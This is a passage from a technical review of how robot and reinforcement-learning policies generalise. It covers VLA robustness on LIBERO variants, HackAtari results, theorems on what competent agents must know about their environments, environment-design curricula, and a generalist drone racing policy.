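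Some models can respond to text without following its meaning. When LIBERO-MOR added one irrelevant clause to the correct instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its undisturbed success and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%, while the other five models kept between 60% and 73%. OpenVLA-OFT failed this test even though it kept about two thirds of its success under the other changes of wording.

General-purpose AI models that control the arm directly tend to have the opposite problem. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), they could identify the right object but often couldn't move it reliably. The best of the seven models tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 45 out of 100.

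### Memorised movements

A policy may also repeat a movement that no longer fits the scene. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing and put nothing in its place, the robot still reached for the usual spot and closed its hand. It also grasped a can of alphabet soup when they put one in the dressing's place, though that alone could be a recognition mistake.

They then moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π₀ stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π₀.₅ stopped at roughly 0.4 units. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the two layout changes separately. Adding extra objects to the scene made little difference to five of their models, but success fell sharply when the target was moved from where the models had learned to reach.

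Memorised movements are also hard to combine. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given one instruction to do both in sequence.

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *RoboPlayground*, using tasks written by users. A person describes a toy-block task in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a simulated task with starting positions and a test for success. The software also checks that the finished arrangement is physically stable. Wang and colleagues trained six policies on the same demonstrations, then tested them on 12 new tasks that changed the wording, the appearance or the required sequence of actions. The table shows results for a policy modelled on NVIDIA's GR00T robot model.

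| Similar task in training | Success | New task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place two blocks on a patch | 96% | Place two blocks on a green patch | 90% |
| Put the red block on the left | 68% | Put the yellow block on the left | 78% |
| Stack red on yellow | 66% | Stack green on blue | 62% |
| Stack yellow on red | 56% | Take a stack apart and rebuild it | 2% or less |
| Place two blocks on a patch | 96% | Stack two blocks on the patch | 2% or less |

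None of the six policies succeeded in more than 2% of trials on the last two new tasks. The policies differed in how they handled changes of wording. One that produces actions through a small added network stacked red on yellow in 56% of trials but never stacked green on blue, although it had the same underlying language model and training data as the GR00T-style policy.

Some of the zeros in these results may reflect a lack of basic skill rather than a failure to generalise. All the policies also scored zero at stacking blue blocks, but even the best one succeeded in no more than 22% of trials on the multi-block stacking tasks it had trained on.

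### Games that become easier

A lower score after a change can also mean that the new task is harder. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and elsewhere addressed this problem with Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced modified versions of the games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used HackAtari mainly to simplify games or change their appearance. They tested agents on 17 games, and the agents had trained only on the original versions. DQN, PPO and IMPALA in the table are standard training methods.

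| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Kangaroo, original | 9,669 | 13,525 | 6,244 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |

In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In the modified game, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, which removes this cue even though the ball is as visible as before. Similarly, de Haan and colleagues' driving network could predict braking from the brake light.

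In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo that must reach her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts makes the route safe, but the agents then scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned the wrong goal, fighting enemies rather than rescuing the joey. The Breakout agents had trouble with perception instead, since the paddle and ball changed colour but the rules and movements stayed the same.

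About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the games. Part of the gain may come from practice, because people always played the modified version last. Even so, they handled the changes far better than the agents did. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

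The size of the loss depends strongly on which changes researchers choose. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) used a different selection of games and another measure, and its agent with image input lost only 7% on HackAtari variations but 88% when trimming the empty border shifted the whole picture slightly. Agents that received exact object positions instead of images lost 30% or 62% on the HackAtari variations, depending on the network. With positions measured relative to the player or another important object, the same networks lost 4% and 7%. Accurate perception was therefore not enough, because the form of the input also mattered.

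These tests may soon become easier to extend. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites the Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, without finding the right values in memory.

### Narrow training or fast decisions?

Researchers tested most of the robot models above on modified versions of tasks that the models had learned from demonstrations. The failures may therefore show the effect of narrow fine-tuning rather than a limit of fast policies. The same may be true of a drone policy trained on a single track.

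Policies can improve without becoming slower. The extra demonstrations that helped π₀ in Xing and colleagues' experiment did not slow the model down. In *See What Matters*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a policy became both faster and more robust. A small added network selects a few points in each camera image, so the main network doesn't have to process the whole image. With 16 points instead of 256 image patches, π₀ finished LIBERO tasks in an average of 6.1 seconds instead of 8.2, and its success rate rose from 94.4% to 96.0%. On a real robot, a similar change to another model raised success in unfamiliar conditions by 28.6%.

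Newer models also do much better on LIBERO-Plus:

| Model | Overall success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| ABot-M0, without training on the modified tasks | 80.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% |
| W³H-VLA | 88.2% |

The ABot-M0 result comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), and the last two from *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Beyond Which* (2026). High averages still hide weaknesses. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of trials with a new starting pose but only 58.4% with a changed layout. The model in *APT* (2026) did better with changed layouts (80.1%) than with new starting poses (63.1%).

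Progress has been slower on LIBERO-PRO, which also changes the task itself. W³H-VLA reached 62.2%, compared with 53.3% for the model it builds on. Broad training does not remove the problem either. Tang and colleagues cite results on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, for four generalist policies trained on a large collection of real robot recordings. The policies' success rates ranged from 7.2% to 36.8%. Both the tasks and the switch from real to simulated images were new to these policies, so the scores do not show how much each affected performance.

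The strongest result on new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes comes from a slow policy. Tang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to reason in writing before each arm movement. They trained it on the same LIBERO tasks as π₀.₅, but rewarded success in simulation instead of providing demonstrations.

| Test | π₀.₅ | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
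| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model lost about as many points as π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Plus, where most changes affect what the robot sees. It had an advantage when the robot had to do something different. Each movement took about 4.3 seconds of reasoning on a fast processor. Less reasoning reduced this to about 1.1 seconds, but success on standard LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

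The reasoning model evidently needs its reasoning time, but the comparison does not prove that a fast policy with the same training would fail. The two models differ in their original training, in how they were trained on the LIBERO tasks, and in whether they reason before acting. Narrow training tasks alone cannot explain the collapse of π₀.₅, since the reasoning model was trained on the same tasks and kept most of its success rate.

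## What an agent must know to handle many goals and changed environments

A robot that closes its hand where the salad dressing used to be lacks some knowledge of its surroundings. There are now several theorems about how much an agent must know to do well on many goals or under many changes to its environment. They show that if an agent does well on a broad enough range of problems, an observer can reconstruct a model of the environment from its choices alone, so its policy must contain the information in that model.

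The idea that any good controller of a system must have a model of it goes back to a common reading of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and this response can be trivial.

### Changed environments and causal models

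Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen table by a short route over tiles or a detour over carpet. When the tiles are slippery, somebody usually puts out a warning sign. Recordings would show that the sign and the slippery floor tend to occur together, but the robot couldn't tell from this alone whether slippery floors lead people to put out the sign or the sign makes floors slippery. If a child then puts the sign on a dry floor, the short route is still safe, but a robot that thinks the sign makes floors slippery would take the detour.

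A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. An intervention is a change to a variable from outside, written do(*X* = *x*). Say the tiles are slippery 20% of the time overall and 90% of the time when the sign is out. If the child puts out the sign regardless of the floor, the chance of slippery tiles is still 20%:

*P*(slippery | sign out) = 0.9, but *P*(slippery | do(sign out)) = 0.2.

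Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. In this example, the short route gives a reward of 1 on dry tiles and −1 on slippery ones, and the detour gives 0. After the child's intervention, the short route has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A robot that relies on the recorded correlation expects −0.8 from the short route and takes the detour, so its regret is 0.6.

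Richens and Everitt consider an agent that keeps its regret low under a large set of interventions. These include fixing any variable in the environment at some value, shifting it by a constant, and choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Handling unknown changes is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

An observer who knows the rewards can recover the causal model by finding where the agent's choice flips. Suppose the robot sees neither the sign nor the tiles. It knows only that somebody has put out the sign with probability *q*, and has otherwise made the tiles slippery. Let *p* be the chance of slippery tiles after somebody puts out the sign. The expected reward of the short route is

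*q*(1 − 2*p*) − (1 − *q*),

which is zero at *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.2, a robot without regret takes the detour when *q* is below 0.625 and the short route when it is above. An observer who sees the switch at 0.625 can calculate that *p* = 0.2. Repeating the test with the sign put away gives 0.625 again, so the sign has no effect on the tiles. If the variable were mopping instead of the sign, the two tests would give different values of *p*.

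Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the optimal policies under all these interventions determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the reward. The exceptions depend on fine-tuned coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the reward but never its average. If the agent's regret is small, the observer recovers an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

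They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms.

An agent derives its policy from its training data, so the data must contain enough information to determine the causal direction. More recordings of signs and floors will not determine it without further assumptions, and the same is true of the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example. Observations from a changed environment can help. For example, if more signs appear after somebody wets the floor, the floor influences the sign.

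The proof covers single decisions that do not affect the environment, such as choosing a route, which does not make the tiles slippery. Most robot actions change what happens next. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of such decisions in 2025. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes in every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.

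### New goals and transition probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a second theorem, about an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Let *P* be a transition probability, the chance of a particular next state after a particular action.

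A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the shelf, grasping the mug and returning to the table. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals, here three. If a goal offers alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ = 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this condition for every goal up to depth *n*.

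Theorem 1 proves that an observer can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the robot's grasp lifts a mug from the shelf. The robot must grasp the mug ten times, putting it back after each success. It can turn left first and achieve the goal if at most *k* grasps succeed, or turn right first and achieve it if more than *k* succeed. Its first turn therefore shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

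If each grasp succeeds with probability 0.7, the probability of more than six successes in ten attempts is 0.65, so the robot should turn right when *k* = 6. The probability of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it should turn left when *k* = 7. The observer sees the robot switch at seven and estimates the success probability as 7/10. A failure rate of 0.1 does not change this, because the robot may pick the less likely outcome only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other.

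Each try adds two subgoals (performing the action and getting the required result), and the first turn adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.1.

| True probability *P* | Depth 11 (5 tries) | Depth 101 (50 tries) | Depth 1,001 (500 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is larger than 0.01 at depths 11 and 101, so an agent can meet the conditions at these depths and still treat the event as impossible. The bound falls below 0.01 only beyond depth 221. A robot could therefore be competent at fairly long tasks without having learned that it drops one glass in a hundred.

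An agent that pursues long goals needs accurate knowledge even if it often fails. A failure rate of 0.9 at depth 901 gives the same bound as a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals for each transition. An agent that does well on these goals has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still good on average. These agents planned with an explicit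 learned model, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract such a model from behaviour but does not test whether agents trained without one acquire it.

An agent needs to know less to handle new goals than to handle a changed environment. The transition function gives the probability that the sign will be out and the tiles slippery at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal as long as nobody interferes. It does not generally show which of the two influences the other at a given moment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs this extra causal knowledge to cope with changes to the environment.

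### What a task-tuned policy can do without

Theorem 2 of the same paper concerns myopic agents, whose goals must be achieved at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy does not bound any individual transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one grip succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent chooses the same grip as it would if the figures were 20% and 10%.

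A policy trained for one goal has to get only a few comparisons between actions right. A racing drone's policy must find the best manoeuvre at each point of its track, but many different laws of motion could make the same manoeuvres best. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that determining the full transition function requires the optimal policy for more than one goal.

The analogy with myopic agents is limited. A drone that slows down before a bend gives up speed now for a better position later, so its policy isn't myopic and Theorem 2 does not apply to it. Neither theorem proves that a task-tuned policy lacks a world model, because training may produce one even though the task does not require it. The Kangaroo agents, for example, may have known how the game works and still failed because they pursued the wrong goal.

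### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Many trained policies choose at random between actions, and few robots see the full state. In February 2026, Cifuentes extended Theorem 1 to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time, so its failure rate is never above one half, but its choices carry no information. The bound is also looser, at 0.12 instead of 0.07 for *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries.

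The extension to hidden states implies, surprisingly, that even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities to do well on these goals. Only the first action requires this knowledge, because it decides which side of the bet the agent takes. After that, the agent can move at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and try the right action often enough.

This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between several successes and several failures in a row.

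Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a different conclusion about hidden states by using tests that refer to observations. With such tests, different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour, so good performance does not generally reveal the transition probabilities. It does require a memory that distinguishes between histories with clearly different predicted outcomes. This setting seems closer to that of a real robot, which can usually judge its success only by what it observes. Nayebi also proves that, in fully visible environments, low average regret over the bets is enough to recover an approximate model. This helps to explain how Richens and colleagues got good estimates from agents that failed on some goals.

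Yamin and colleagues study an agent that must work out which environment it is in. Suppose two kitchens look the same from the doorway, but a robot should drive straight on in one and turn back in the other, where its wheels would slip. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories at the doorway. If the robot always reaches the doorway, the wrong choice there lowers the reward by 1, and the policy is within 0.1 of the best possible reward in each kitchen, then someone who saw only its memory at the doorway could identify the kitchen at least 90% of the time (ignoring discounting). A policy that reacts only to the current image cannot do this well in both kitchens, however large its network.

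### From the theorems to real agents

The theorems show that a competent policy contains certain information, but not how the agent uses it. An agent can satisfy Theorem 1 without simulating anything before it acts. "World model" here means transition probabilities that an observer can calculate from the agent's choices, though researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and other systems (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

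Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This is right if it means that such agents must learn how their environment works. It does not mean that engineers must build a separate model or have the agent plan with it, because training a policy directly could also give the agent this knowledge.

The proofs don't limit how fast the agent may decide. A fast policy could store the information in its network's weights, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network stores the results of search. It could hardly store a separate answer for every goal, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the 20-state environments had at most 500 non-zero transition probabilities, and a network could in principle encode those and compute its answers from them.

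The theorems also assume competence and do not explain how to achieve it. Separate theorems on planning and imitation address how much data an agent needs. The required competence may also be unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed failure rate below 1, a deterministic agent that has no memory and is less than optimal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore expect real agents to know some transitions accurately and others poorly.

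Lu and colleagues test transitions one at a time with similar bets. At depth 100, their method guarantees an error of at most 0.67% for a transition that passes, compared with 5.31% under the earlier bound. In a simulated maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed. When its task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it suits simulators better than unfamiliar real-world settings.

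Theorem 1's assumptions about the environment exclude much of ordinary life. The bets repeat an action many times, so the agent must always be able to return to where it started, which a robot cannot do after dropping a glass. The transition probabilities must also stay the same over time, but they change when floors get wet or motors wear out. Treating the choice of kitchen as part of the state would not extend the theorem to several kitchens, because the robot cannot move between kitchens within an episode and so could not reach every state.

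The 2024 theorem allows the environment to change, but only in variables it already contains. Neither theorem covers a robot that encounters a new kind of object, such as its first teapot. Even with familiar objects, a robot that can pursue every goal must know what happens when it handles them in new combinations of object and position, such as the 70 pairs that its training left out. It can know this only if what it learned from the other 30 pairs also applies to those 70.

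## Training one fast policy on many environments

The most direct way to prepare a policy for many situations is to train it in many environments. The extra work happens during training, so the finished policy can be as fast as one tuned to a single task. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the environments.

### Domain randomisation and generated levels

Domain randomisation draws a simulator's settings at random during training. The fetching robot might practise on a slippery floor in dim light, then on a rough floor with a heavier mug. Roboticists introduced the method around 2017 to prepare policies trained in simulation for real machines. Kirk and colleagues explain that the random settings are meant to cover the test conditions. They also note that training becomes harder and needs more experience as the environments become more varied.

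Procedural generation applies the same idea to whole layouts, which a program builds from a random seed. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to measure how many environments a policy needs to generalise. In their game CoinRun, a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. They trained each policy for 256 million steps on a different number of levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator.

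| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

How many training levels are needed depends on the network and the game. A smaller network trained on 2,000 levels solved only 75.6% of new ones. In a maze game, the gap between performance on training mazes and new mazes was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and closed only at about 128,000.

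In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the measurement on the 16 Procgen games and found that closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, policies need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalise to new ones at all. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues attribute this to the natural curriculum created by the mix of easy and hard levels.

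The same paper also tested training on levels in a fixed order. The policies learned to complete the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the levels came in random order, the results showed that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In all these experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. The curves therefore show how many samples a policy needs to master levels from one generator, but not how it would handle levels that the generator cannot produce.

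### Curricula that choose the environments

Random sampling wastes training time on levels that are trivial or impossible. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" algorithm chooses levels for the "student" policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher values every level equally.

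Many methods have the teacher look for levels on which the student has high regret. If the teacher looked for the student's worst levels instead, it would soon propose mazes with no way to the goal. An impossible maze has zero regret because even the best policy fails there.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so each method needs a substitute. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains a second policy, the antagonist, alongside the student. If the antagonist scores 0.9 on a level and the student scores 0.3, the network that designed the level receives the difference, 0.6, as its reward. Once the student has mastered simple levels, the designer has to produce harder ones to get any reward.

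PLR (Prioritized Level Replay) draws levels at random and replays the most useful ones. It scores them using the critic, a network that predicts the student's return during training. If the student does better than the critic predicted, the student is probably still improving on that level. ACCEL also makes small edits to high-scoring levels, so easy levels can gradually become hard.

Other scores, such as learnability and learning progress, are not meant to estimate regret. Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's success rate on the level. It is highest (0.25) when the student succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and is zero if the student always succeeds or always fails. Learning progress is the change in return since the student's last visit to the level.

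The choice of score matters because the substitutes for regret can be poor. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing substitutes fail to identify challenging levels, and that this becomes a bigger problem as environments get larger.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. Each level has eight parameters, including the slope of the ground and the height of stairs, bumps and blocks. The policy cannot see the terrain. The table shows success rates for two of the robots, first on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and then on seven types of structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method used in training.

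| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
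| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Sampling from the full range did badly, even though it gave the most varied training. For all five robots, it was significantly worse than the best method even on full-difficulty levels, which it had trained on, so the easier test levels alone don't explain its poor results. On four of the robots, no method solved more than a fifth of the full-difficulty levels, and a robot that falls over at once probably learns little from the attempt.

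The curriculum in the third row, a simple rule from robotics practice, was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, and ACCEL was among the best in 11. Training only on easy levels did about as well as the simple rule on random terrain but worse on structured terrain, so testing only on the training distribution would have missed the difference. Scores on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped, so longer training could change the ranking.

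### A drone policy for unseen race tracks

Reinforcement learning has produced drone policies that fly faster than human champions on a fixed track, but these policies often crash immediately on a new track. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to race on tracks it had never seen.

The policy receives the drone's orientation, velocity, rotation and previous action. It also receives the position of the next gate relative to the drone, and the position of the following gate relative to the next. It receives no track label or map. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates.

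A program generates each training track by picking random points in a box-shaped space, at least a minimum distance apart, and fitting a smooth closed curve (a B-spline) through them. It then places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing in the curve's direction at that point. If two gates are too close together or a gate is too near the edge of the space, the program starts again. Because the gates all lie on the curve, at least one smooth path passes through all of them.

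The policy trains on 96 tracks at once. The program replaces a track when the policy's reward on it stops changing. To detect this, it takes the last 600 rewards on the track and calculates their rank correlation with time, ρ, which is close to 1 if rewards are rising steadily and close to 0 if they are flat. At each training iteration, it replaces the track with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²).

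This probability is 0.4% for ρ = 0.5, 9% for ρ = 0.1 and 100% for ρ = 0. The rule does not require the best possible lap time, which would take too much computation to find for so many tracks. It replaced about 3,000 tracks during a training run of 500 million steps, which took two hours on one graphics processor.

Training on many tracks in parallel also protects against forgetting. When Green and colleagues trained a policy on four tracks one after another, its success on each track fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next.

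They tested the policies on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 attempts per track from varied starting positions:

| Policy | Success on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Generalist | 69.8% |
| Generalist with camera input | 60.8% |
| Environment as Policy, an earlier method that adapts the training tracks | 2.4% |
| Policy trained on a single track | 0.0% |

People designed nine of the test tracks, and the other 31 came from the same spline method as the training tracks. Most of the test therefore used new draws from the training distribution, which may have favoured the generalist over the earlier method. But the generalist also completed four of the human-designed tracks, both in simulation and with a real drone. The simulated lap times were:

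| Track | Generalist | Environment as Policy | Policy trained on that track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 s | 4.75 s | 2.55 s |
| BigS | 4.51 s | 7.51 s | 4.10 s |
| Kidney | 3.20 s | 4.94 s | 2.34 s |
| SplitS | 5.14 s | crash | 4.70 s |

Green and colleagues describe the generalist as 14.5% slower than the single-track policies, with the difference expressed as a share of the generalist's lap times. As a share of the single-track lap times, the difference averages about 18%, ranging from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney. The real drone was on average 6.6% slower than the simulated one and relied on an external motion-capture system to track its position.

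On the SplitS track, the generalist policy was also about as fast as two controllers that optimise the drone's path during flight. With the same drone parameters, it finished in 5.42 seconds, while the controllers took 5.67 and 5.38 seconds. Those controllers need tuning for each track.

Two further tests suggest that single-track policies fail because they memorise one sequence of inputs and actions, even though their input describes gates in a form that would suit any track. In the first, Green and colleagues added a gate to the Figure8 track on the path that the policy already flew, so the drone could pass through it without changing course. The drone cleared the new gate but then lost stability and crashed. In the second, a policy trained on BigS flew on Kidney and turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction that BigS required.

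Green and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered, using a score that averages 1/(lap time) over the test tracks and counts a failure as zero. The full method scored 0.165. Placing gates uniformly at random instead of along a spline cut the score by about half, to 0.081. Many of the random tracks are impossible, or the policy learns little from them, even though random placement nominally gives more variety.

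The switching rule had a smaller effect. Compared with keeping the same tracks throughout, it raised the score by about 10%, while replacing tracks at random times lowered it by 3%. These comparisons did not use weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps the network's parameters small. The best scores were around 0.11, so weight decay seems to have contributed more than switching. Too much weight decay made training unstable.

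Adding memory to the network lowered the score by 13%, mostly because the drone completed fewer laps. Green and colleagues suggest that the input already contained nearly everything the policy needed. Memory matters more when different environments look the same, as in Yamin and colleagues' two kitchens.

The generalist is also a good starting point for a specialist. After further training on one track, it matched or beat the lap times of a policy trained from scratch, using 23% as many iterations on average. This figure excludes the generalist's initial training.

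The experiments did not test new families of tracks, moving gates or new kinds of obstacle. All the test tracks had six to eight gates, so much longer courses were also untested. A success rate of 70% is still low when a single crash can destroy the machine.

### Generalist robots trained by reinforcement learning

A drone policy can learn from scratch because a simulator can generate thousands of tracks. For robot arms that handle household objects, training usually starts with a generalist policy trained on recordings. Reinforcement learning can then improve that policy, but further training on only one task may make it worse at others.

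Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, studied how this depends on the variety of training tasks. They started with π₀.₅ and had it pick up objects in simulated homes, where it succeeded about 30% of the time. They trained it on between 1 and 144 combinations of object and scene, using three methods:

- **Imitation of successes:** the policy learns to repeat its own successful attempts.
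- **Critic only:** the policy stays unchanged. A critic learns to rate actions, and the robot carries out the best-rated of 32 actions that the policy proposes.
- **Policy updates from a critic:** training changes the policy so that it produces actions the critic rates highly.

After training on a single task, all three methods did worse than the original model on unseen objects. With more tasks, the two critic-based methods overtook it, gaining up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 for new objects. Imitating successes generalised much less.

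More variety helped most when it matched what varied in the test. With eight training tasks, using eight scenes did 6.6 points better in new scenes, while using eight objects did 9.4 points better on new objects. Training on eight objects in one scene each improved on the original model for both new objects and new scenes, but training on one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects. Korniak and colleagues explain that new objects often require new ways of grasping, whereas new scenes mainly look different.

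The similarity between objects also mattered. Results on forks and knives improved once training included spatulas, which require a similar grip. Results on wine bottles and atomisers improved when training grew from 64 to 144 tasks and included more bottle-shaped objects, but the improvement depended on the method:

| Unseen object | Critic only | Policy updates from a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Atomiser, 64 tasks | 29% | 42% |
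| Atomiser, 144 tasks | 42% | 58% |
| Wine bottle, 64 tasks | 24% | 9% |
| Wine bottle, 144 tasks | 44% | 12% |

Policy updates gave better results on atomisers but left the robot far worse at wine bottles than before training. Korniak and colleagues conclude that policy updates work well for objects similar to those in training but can cause forgetting on less similar ones. The critic-only method avoids this forgetting because it keeps every movement the original policy could propose and only chooses among them. However, it makes each decision slower, since the policy must generate 32 candidates, whereas an updated policy can act without the critic.

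On LIBERO, where unseen tasks often involve different movements and goals from the training tasks, training on up to 64 tasks did not improve success on unseen ones. Imitating successes caused substantial forgetting there, while the critic-only method caused very little. All these experiments were run in simulation.

### Inferring the environment while acting

A policy with memory can also infer hidden properties, such as friction or an object's centre of mass, while it acts, much as an agent in the epistemic POMDP can rule out wrong guesses.

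In RL², which Duan and co-authors proposed in 2016, a network with memory receives its previous action and reward along with each observation. Its memory carries over between several episodes in the same environment and is cleared only when the environment changes. Reinforcement learning over many environments therefore favours networks that explore early and use what they find. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory. Kirk and colleagues note that most work of this kind allows several practice episodes in the test environment, so it does not count as zero-shot.

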